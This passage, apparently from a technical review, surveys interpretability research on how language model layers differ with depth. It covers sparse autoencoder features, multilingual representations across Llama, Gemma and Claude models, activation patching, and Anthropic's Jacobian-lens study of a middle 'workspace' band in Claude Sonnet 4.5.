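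Output scores help identify useful features even among those from later layers, where selecting high-scoring features raised the average number of related tokens per generated text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues roughly doubled the score of SAE steering at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, from 0.29 to 0.55, by using only features with output scores of at least 0.1. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher still, at 1.08.

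Deleting a semantic feature in layer 5 changed a logit by more than 1, which can be consistent with output scores near zero in early layers. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the odds of a token by only about 2.7, so a token with a probability of one in 100,000 would still be below one in 30,000.

### Features that affect attention

Middle-layer features could be doing something that no list of tokens reveals. Liu and Deng looked at one possibility, that a feature influences where the next layer's attention heads look. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. For features $i$ and $j$ with decoder vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$, leaving out normalisation, the score is

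$$s_{ij} = \frac{(v_i W_Q)\cdot(v_j W_K)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights and $n$ is the number of dimensions it uses. A high score means that a position where $i$ is active tends to attend to positions where $j$ is active.

In Gemma 2, the average scores were negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama, they were negative in almost every layer but had the largest magnitude in the middle. Liu and Deng interpret both patterns as a peak in attention participation, and explain that the sign doesn't matter because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For instance, scores of (5, 6, 7) and (−2, −1, 0) produce the same attention.

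But by the same reasoning, the size of the average doesn't matter either. The researchers averaged each query's scores over all keys, and adding the same amount to every key's score doesn't change how the query distributes its attention. The mid-layer peak is therefore weak evidence that these features do more to direct attention.

Their results after the softmax are more informative. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten other features. About 40% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 54% in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama were query specialists, and they occurred at every depth. In Gemma, their number rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and attention to the full text. Deleting a specialist typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as deleting a comparable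 feature. Among the layers tested, this effect was by far the largest at layer 5 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 10 in Llama.

These features clearly affect attention, but not mainly in the middle layers. The percentages also come from an artificial competition in which every feature in the dictionary is active at once, whereas normally only a small fraction are.

In Gemma, semantic features generally had lower attention scores than other features. In Llama's early layers, features tied to input tokens could have higher scores. This would make sense if attention in those layers uses token identity to assemble words, as Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 suggest.

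### Features for a single word

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies features that respond to one word and its variants. For example, one feature in GPT-2 small fires on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". The paper's collection contains 3.9 million SAE features from six models.

In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 single-token features (91%) were in layer 0, the first layer, where they made up only 1.35% of the dictionary. The total depends heavily on the definition, and would have been 4,227 without the requirement that the token be a complete word.

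For the other models, Cho and colleagues mostly used a different method. They compared each decoder vector with the input embedding of every token and selected features with one clearly best match. A feature had to be in the top 1% of its layer by this measure and have a cosine above 0.2 with the matching token. Because no layer can have more than 1% of its features selected, this method couldn't have found a concentration like the one in GPT-2's first layer. The counts are still useful where they fall well below the limit:

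| Model and SAEs | Early peak | One-third depth | Two-thirds depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 157 | 99 | 63 | 101 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 157 | 76 | 56 | 141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 328 | 36 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 322 | 317 | 71 | 166 |

The first three rows agree with Liu and Deng. In the tied Gemma models, the number of features that match an input embedding falls and then recovers, while in Llama it falls and ends at one. The last row is for SAEs that an independent researcher trained on the same Gemma 2 2B. In these SAEs the decline starts much later, so the position of the dip depends partly on the SAE.

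### What happens when these features are deleted

Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features in 4,096 passages and measured the effect on the logit of each feature's own token. They tested 208 layers, counting a layer twice if it had two sets of SAEs. In 178 of them, deleting these features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting other features with similar activation. Most of the exceptions were in Gemma 3 1B, where the difference was significant in only 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope.

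In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, which reduces the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. However, across the Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B SAEs, deleting early features caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as deleting late ones. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features support later processing, while late features shape the output directly.

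Deleting an early feature causes more total disruption partly because more layers come after it. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first quarter has roughly eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. Deleting it would therefore cause about eight times as much total disruption even if every deletion disturbed each later layer equally.

In Llama, by contrast, the drop was largest at layer 1 (1.83), stayed between roughly 0.4 and 1 in most later layers, and shrank at the end. Since the method selects features that match Llama's *input* embeddings, it probably misses most of the late-layer features that predict output tokens. The rising effect in Gemma may therefore be another consequence of tied embeddings.

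### Different SAEs, different answers

Cho and colleagues consider the effect of the SAE itself their most important finding. With Llama Scope, a token's rank in the logit lens at most doubled after 96 to 98% of deletions, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. With most of the SAEs for Gemma, this was true of only 62 to 71% of deletions. But Llama Scope was available only for Llama-based models, so the difference may come from the models rather than the SAEs. Deletions also lowered logits far more in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma, so calling its features redundant is questionable.

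The comparisons within one model are more convincing. In 627 cases, Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK SAEs both had a feature for the same token in the same layer of a Gemma model. Deleting the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers nearly twice as much as deleting the Gemma Scope feature. For the token "al" in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with one SAE and 2.72 with the other. The number of later layers that a deletion disrupted matched between the two SAEs in 93% of pairs for tokens from code and mathematics, but in only 29% for function words.

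BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed number of active features per batch of tokens, while those in Gemma Scope use a learned threshold for each feature. This difference is at most part of the explanation. In a more controlled comparison at layer 1, deleting features from SAEs with thresholds did more damage than deleting features from SAEs with a fixed number of active features. A difference between layers could therefore reflect how well each layer's SAE happened to train, and a difference between models could reflect who trained the SAEs.

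### Features that are active much of the time

SAE training favours features that are rarely active, but some fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers have often suspected that these dense features are a flaw of the training method. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features instead had little effect on how many dense features an SAE learned. Many dense features also come in pairs with opposite directions, so each pair represents the two ends of one scale.

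Dense features respond to different things at different depths. Those that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10. In the first few layers, other dense features largely separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

Some middle-layer features correspond to different topics in different texts. A pair of features in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues boosted such features and asked a language model to judge which of the pair's two topics the generated text was closer to. For the pairs that responded best, the judge was unsure in only 2 to 5% of cases when it compared the generated text with examples from the same passage, but in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages.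 These features may track whichever topic is active, in which case no fixed label would fit them, though the researchers can't rule out that they represent something general but hard to name.

In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter, such as "M" or "T". A larger group, about 40%, responds unusually strongly to a few directions in the residual stream that have little direct effect on token scores. Activity in those directions can still affect the prediction, because the model rescales the stream just before the unembedding converts it to scores.

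As a simplified example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, only the first of which affects the logits, and the model divides the stream by its length. The vector (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), but (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding 4 to the second coordinate has reduced the rescaled first coordinate by 40%. All the logits shrink with it, so the prediction becomes less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of features, the model became more confident, and this effect was much weaker when they kept the rescaling fixed. Lad and colleagues' proposed final stage, which adjusts the model's confidence, could work partly through features like these.

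This is one of the few SAE results that show a change from structure to meaning to output within a single model. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features and studied the types in detail only in Gemma 2 2B.

### Following features from layer to layer

Each layer has its own separately trained SAE, so feature 500 in one layer is unrelated to feature 500 in the next. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) matched features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small by their activations on ten million tokens. Two features counted as the same feature passed on if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. By this measure, a feature for "panic" persisted from layer 0 through at least layer 5.

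At each step, more than half of the features had no match in the next layer, and in later layers about 80% had none. Some features seem to combine earlier ones. A feature for Estonia in layer 2 fired almost only when two features in layer 1 did, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Other features became narrower. One in layer 2 responded to "evidence" in courts, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responded only to evidence in court. Distinguishing the uses of a word requires later features that are more specific than earlier ones, so features don't simply become more general with depth.

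The rate of turnover depends greatly on how strictly researchers define a match. Cho and colleagues analysed the same SAEs but compared the directions of decoder vectors, accepting a cosine as low as 0.3. By that standard, 87% of layer 0 features had no close match in layer 1, but only 16% of layer 1 features had none in layer 2, and 60 to 70% of features persisted from each later layer to the next. The break after layer 0 is consistent with Lad and colleagues' suggestion that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding.

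Some turnover would appear even if the model's features didn't change, because SAE training isn't fully repeatable. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers train an SAE on a language model from different random starts. Balcells and colleagues looked for the vanished features in the part of the next layer that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. The features may still be present in another form, for example split across several new ones. Correlations also can't prove that an earlier feature causes a later one, although Balcells and colleagues found in deletion tests that it often does.

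### Random networks as a control

Some results raise the question of whether SAE features reflect anything the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. On layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, for example 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability. The paper also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency. Three of four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. If some layers have more rare features than others, SAEs will distort comparisons between layers.

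Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs at different depths of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions of these models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to identify where the feature fires. In many cases, especially in larger models, the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. A random network still carries information about its input tokens, so an SAE can find features that fire on a particular word, such as "panic", even in an untrained model.

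However, Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many tokens each feature responds to. They calculated an entropy like the one above, with $p_t$ as the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$. It is 0 for a feature that fires only on "panic" and $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ for one that fires equally on eight tokens. This entropy increased with depth in trained models, while in random ones it was mostly lower and didn't show the same rise.

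Training therefore produces the decline in token-specific features with depth. Sainsbury and colleagues found the same decline in a small transformer trained on medical records, where each token is a coded event such as a test result or a drug. At layer 0, 46% of SAE features responded to a single type of token, compared with 0.5% at layer 6. But token-specific features in early layers are only weak evidence of learning, since they also occur in random networks. They aren't evidence of de-tokenization either, because a feature for one token doesn't have to combine tokens. The methods of Liu and Deng and of Cho and colleagues compare features only with single vocabulary items, so they would miss a feature for a word split into several tokens, such as "stragglers".

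A feature can respond to many tokens without being abstract. Heap and colleagues ran a further control in which they replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The features in this control had consistently high entropy, meaning that they responded to many different tokens, but their explanations were hardly better than chance. Explanations worked much better for the trained models, so the features in their later layers aren't just noise. However, a feature can have a good explanation and still cover only a loose collection of related words. A stricter test of abstraction is whether a feature responds to the same idea in entirely different tokens, such as the same statement in English and Chinese.

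## Text in several languages: where features are shared and where they are language-specific

A feature that is active on "small", "petit" and "小" can't be responding to a particular token, because the three words share no tokens. If the middle layers represent ideas, a statement should activate many of the same features there in any language the model knows. Features near the input and output should differ between languages, because the tokens differ.

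### Llama 2 between French and Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. Each translation prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and an opening quotation mark, after which the model had to supply "花". The prompts contained no English. The researchers chose Chinese words that are one token and have a one-token English translation, so they could read the probabilities of "花" and "flower" at every layer.

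In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, the process had three phases:

| Layers | What the logit lens shows | Token energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost equal probability for every token | About 20% |
| 41–70 | The English translation is the most likely | About 20% |
| 71–80 | The Chinese translation is the most likely | Rises to about 30% |

Token energy measures how closely the stream $h$ lines up with the tokens' output vectors $u_t$, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another:

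$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

In Llama 2's middle layers, most of the residual stream points in directions that hardly affect the next token. Wendler and colleagues therefore think these layers represent the concept itself, and that English words lie closer to it than Chinese ones do, rather than that the model translates into English and then into Chinese.

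The logit lens could show an English word in the middle layers even if the stream there represents only a concept. Suppose, as an invented example, that the stream has two coordinates, one for the concept of a flower and one for language. The output vector is (2, 1) for "flower" and (1, −1) for "花". A stream of (5, 0) contains no information about language, but it gives "flower" a score of 10 and "花" a score of 5, which makes "flower" about 148 times as likely. If a late layer then adds −3 to the language coordinate, the scores become 7 and 8, and "花" becomes the more likely word. The logit lens would show the same sequence if the model did produce the English word first, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. The tuned lens can't either, because it is trained to match the final prediction and would tend to hide any English in earlier layers.

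The pattern was similar when the model filled in a missing word and, in most languages, when it repeated a word. When it repeated Chinese words, however, the probability of the Chinese token rose together with that of the English token. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when a language has its own token for the word. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian words.

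The researchers interpret the first phase as assembling tokens into words and larger units, much like de-tokenization. But the logit lens shows almost nothing in those layers, so this experiment supports the account of the middle and late layers better than the account of the early ones.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The next year, Anthropic looked for shared features directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. It used the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP, but a feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

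$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

$x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. As with SAEs, training penalises errors and feature activity.

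Researchers who train a separate SAE for each layer may find the same feature in several layers, because it persists through the network. A cross-layer transcoder can represent that feature once, at the layer where it takes its input from the residual stream. Researchers can then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others on a particular prompt, and draw the result as a graph.

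The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features but still only approximates the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens the model predicted with high confidence. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why.

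### The opposite of "small"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened when researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so that the next token would be the answer. The main steps were similar in all three languages:

1. Early features on the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent its meaning as a size. In the French prompt, other features assemble the word "contraire" from its tokens.
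2. At the quotation mark, another group of early features identifies the language of the text.
3. In the middle layers, features for opposites combine with those for smallness to activate features for largeness.
4. Late features combine largeness with the language and raise the score of the right word, such as "grand" in French.

The researchers classed 27 of the features in these graphs as multilingual, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the computations overlap a great deal but aren't identical.

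Interventions give stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. But the synonym features had to be six times as active as normal, which suggests they carry only part of the instruction.

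One question about antonyms says little about text in general, so the researchers also had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they compared the set of features $A$ that were active anywhere in a paragraph with the set $B$ for its translation:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each version activates 300 features and 200 of them are shared, the two versions activate 400 distinct features, so the overlap is 200/400, or 50%. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which measures how much comes from features that are active on almost any text.

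The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. Neither pair shares an alphabet, so similar spelling can't explain it. But the comparison covers only two models and doesn't separate the effect of size from their other differences.

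Anthropic's researchers also noticed that a text and its translation share more active features when the text is longer. This could simply be because longer passages give irrelevant features more chances to be active in both versions. To test this, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The last sentences shared more features, although they weren't longer on average. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. Irrelevant features would not have produced either difference, so the model probably builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that how abstract a layer looks depends partly on how much text comes before the token.

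### Two kinds of language-specific feature

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues counted features by layer in Llama 3.2 1B, using SAEs trained on its MLP outputs, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). They considered only features that, in at least one of 15 languages, were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the sample texts. A feature counted as specific to one language if it was less than half as frequent in every other. For example, a feature active on 40% of Spanish tokens would be specific to Spanish only if it was active on less than 20% of tokens in each of the other languages.

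Of about two million features, 540 were specific to one language, and most of these were in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly across layers. Those shared by nine to fifteen languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

Suppressing the features specific to one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others, and activating them could make it write in that language. Features for the same language can respond to different kinds of content. In the last layer, one English feature responds mainly to conversational speech and another to names, dates and similar elements of factual writing.

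These counts are compatible with the SoLU report, which found neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans in the early layers. A feature for one German word could never be active on 10% of German tokens, so Andrylie and colleagues would have excluded it. Language-specific features seem to be of two kinds. Early ones often recognise a particular word in a particular language, while many late ones are active throughout a text and help keep the output in one language. The late kind favours a whole language's vocabulary, so it differs somewhat from what the SoLU report calls re-tokenization, which spells out a chosen word.

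The strict frequency rule also excludes features for most ideas, such as smallness. Some of the widely shared features that remain may therefore respond to things that occur in nearly all text, such as punctuation, rather than to abstract ideas.

This could help explain why Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a different pattern in the early layers of the same model. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over five languages, then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to frequent features. The average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, as in Haiku. An early layer could contain many very frequent shared features and still have a low average because it also has many features for individual words.

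Harrasse and colleagues also trained small models and found that Arabic words took more of the early layers to process. The tokenizer often split these words into small fragments, even though it had been built from equal amounts of text in each language, and layers up to layer 3 of a 12-layer model were still combining the fragments. The same relative depth may therefore correspond to a slightly different stage of processing in each language, even within one model.

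### When the language and the content are fixed

Feature counts don't show when a model settles on what to write and in which language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, investigated this with activation patching in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time:

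| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At the last position, the output language was therefore in place before the concept was. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the reverse.

They then tested whether the concept is really separate from the language. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. Averaging the vectors for "book" in $k$ languages gives

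$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

so the concept survives intact while the language parts blur together. If the model instead had a separate representation of "book" for each language, the average might mean nothing to it. The researchers averaged vectors from prompts with five different input languages and put the result in place of the French word for "lemon". Llama 2 translated it into the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the vector came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such improvement. The result held for several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only for simple concepts that exist in all the languages.

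Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, extended the method to whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translated well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, but badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Then they copied the vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they used a vector from a successful translation of a different sentence. If this vector helps just as much, it must be supplying something other than the sentence's content.

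In Gemma 3 4B (34 layers), vectors from layer 16 usually made the model write in English when the successful translation was into English, and the improvement was the same whichever sentence they came from. From layer 17 on, vectors from the right sentence worked better. In a four-option reading test, accuracy with the right vector rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left it near chance. But "content" in that test may mean little more than the answer's letter.

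| Position where the effect begins | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | Layer 16 (47%) | Layer 18 (56%) | Layer 13 (41%) |
| Content | Layer 17 (50%) | Layer 19 (59%) | Layer 14 (44%) |
| Choice between closely related languages | Layer 24 (71%) | Layer 28 (88%) | Layer 24 (75%) |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start with English as a default, then add the content, and settle on the actual language last. English comes before content in all three models, but in Llama the switch is gradual and takes several layers, which makes the one-layer gap less convincing.

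The evidence for the last row is weaker. In Gemma, copying a vector switched the output from Norwegian to Swedish in at most 12% of cases, and from Ukrainian to Russian in at most 8%. The logit lens provides some support, since the probability of Cyrillic letters in translations into Russian stayed at 10% or less until layer 23 and rose to 38% at layer 24. But Gemma also switched early to other common languages in the Latin alphabet, so the default isn't purely English. That would also fit the Llama 2 experiment, where the output language was set to Italian before the concept was set.

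These layers show when information has reached the last position, not when the model first computes it. The name of the target language is in the prompt, so later layers can still look it up through attention. That may be why copying a single vector so rarely changed Norwegian into Swedish.

Qian and Scherrer also tried to switch the output to English using SAE features. The full vectors put 76 to 97% of Gemma's outputs into English, but adding and removing a few language features left the share at 0 to 5%. Andrylie and colleagues changed the output language more successfully, but they altered many features across several layers and at every position. Language features evidently affect the output language, but they may not capture everything that determines it at a single layer.

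### Whether the shared space is English

A feature active in three languages would be less abstract than it looks if the middle layers simply held English words. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main word choices in a space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages. The English words were mostly nouns and verbs. When Llama wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in earlier layers, but grammatical words such as "du" didn't.

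Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals by adding a vector to the residual stream. Vectors derived from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. This result doesn't depend on the logit lens, so it is the better evidence of the two. But it could also mean that the models represent the same concepts more clearly in English because they have seen much more English text. The improvement from averaging over languages in Llama 2 suggests that vectors from a single language contain some noise.

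How English the middle layers look depends heavily on the measuring method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a probe that ignores output tokens. At each layer, the probe learns where residual stream vectors tend to lie for text in each language, then checks which language's region a new vector falls into. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the probe did. In Apertus 8B, a particularly multilingual model, when the probe picked a language other than the question's, that language was almost never English.

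The probe has its own bias, because the residual stream for a French question may keep traces of French however the model represents the concept. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method is right, since nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. But their results make it hard to treat English words in the logit lens's output as proof that a model works in English.

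Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the share of English in the training data. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model on equal amounts of the other four languages. In every case, features were most multilingual in the middle layers, and in the model without English the peak was at layers 5 and 6. Shared features in the middle layers therefore don't require English or any other dominant language.

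As English's share of the training data grew, the overlap between the features used for English and for other languages rose from 77% to 84%. In Haiku, the shared features for largeness often raise the score of the English word directly, while other languages depend more on additional language features. Models trained mostly on English most likely represent many ideas in a form that several languages share, but that makes English words the easiest to produce.

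A model may also need enough layers before its middle layers become more multilingual than the rest. Harrasse and colleagues found that features in their 4-layer models were about equally multilingual at every depth. But these models were trained on simple translated stories instead of web text, so the data could also explain the difference from deeper models.

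## Claude Sonnet 4.5: the middle layers that hold concepts the model can report

The logit lens often shows English words halfway through a model that is about to write Chinese, but it doesn't show whether the model uses those words. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a lens designed to find what a model is in a position to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's most detailed account of how layers differ with depth since the SoLU report. They mainly study Claude Sonnet 4.5 and check key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

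### From a small change to a list of words

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a word in the same direction as the output does. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures what each direction leads to. Gurnee and colleagues build and use it in three steps:

1. They run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final stream, both at that position and at every later position $t'$. The result is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian.
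2. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
3. To read a vector from layer $\ell$, they multiply it by the averaged matrix and apply the logit lens.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

The averaging matters because the same concept leads to different words in different texts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small push in one direction changes the scores of two words by these amounts:

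| Text | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 1 | 3 |
| A page about webs | 2 | 0 |
| A horror story | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

In the first text, the push mainly promotes "eight", but on average it promotes "spider" more, so "spider" is the better label for the direction.

Anthropic invited three commentaries on the paper, from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, a group around the philosopher Patrick Butlin, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. They appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Nanda explains that including later positions helps because a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" straight away, even though it is unlikely to be the next word.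 He reads the paper's comparisons as showing that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens.

The lenses differ most on questions with a hidden step. For one question that led through "Mars" to the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only fragments in the layers below. The tuned lens showed "red" without the earlier steps, because it is trained to guess the final answer.

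Each token also has its own J-lens direction at each layer, which researchers can use to change what the model represents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers swapped the residual stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

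### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" band from about L38 to L92, and a short "motor" band at the end. The name "workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

L38 and L92 are depths in the model as percentages, not layer indices. The team sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and rescaled their positions to run from 0 to 100, so the tenth sample, 9/24 or 37.5% of the way through, is L38. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary still has "L9–13" for layers that the paper calls L38–54, which fits the same conversion. The samples are about four percentage points apart, so they can't locate a boundary more precisely than that.

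Five measurements support the division:

| Measurement | Before about L38 | L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | One block of similar layers | A long second block | A small third block |
| Match between the lens's top words and the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Peakedness of the readout | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
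| Dimensions that the lens vectors span | Few | Many | Somewhat more |

The similarity score is CKA, which Lad and colleagues also used. Here it compares how the J-lens vectors for different tokens are arranged relative to one another at each pair of layers. Peakedness is the kurtosis of the word scores minus 3, so a bell curve scores zero. Persistence helps distinguish a topic from a token, because a word that keeps the top score as the text continues probably describes more than the current token.

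One example shows the second boundary. The researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the lens showed "orange" across a range of middle layers, then "edly", the piece that completes "crookedly", in the final layers.

The outer bands resemble the early and late layers described in the SoLU paper, but the boundaries don't match the four stages of Lad and colleagues. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the models Lad and colleagues studied, which would be inside the workspace band. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one. Their lens sometimes shows the next token well before L92.

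The five measurements are also less independent than they look, since they all use the same averaged matrices. In the early layers, the lens vectors lie close to a low-dimensional space, so the lens can distinguish only a few kinds of input and would give vague readouts whatever the stream contained. Averaging could cause this, because if an early direction makes "spider" more likely in some texts and less likely in others, the effects cancel.

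Gurnee and colleagues are also unsure whether early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form that the J-lens can't read. Early layers certainly contain some information. In other models they assemble words and represent the topic of a passage, and early features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "small" as a size.

### Halfway between two countries

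To test the first boundary without relying on the lens, the researchers gave the model an input that was partly one country and partly another. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and filled the next position with a mixture of two embeddings:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

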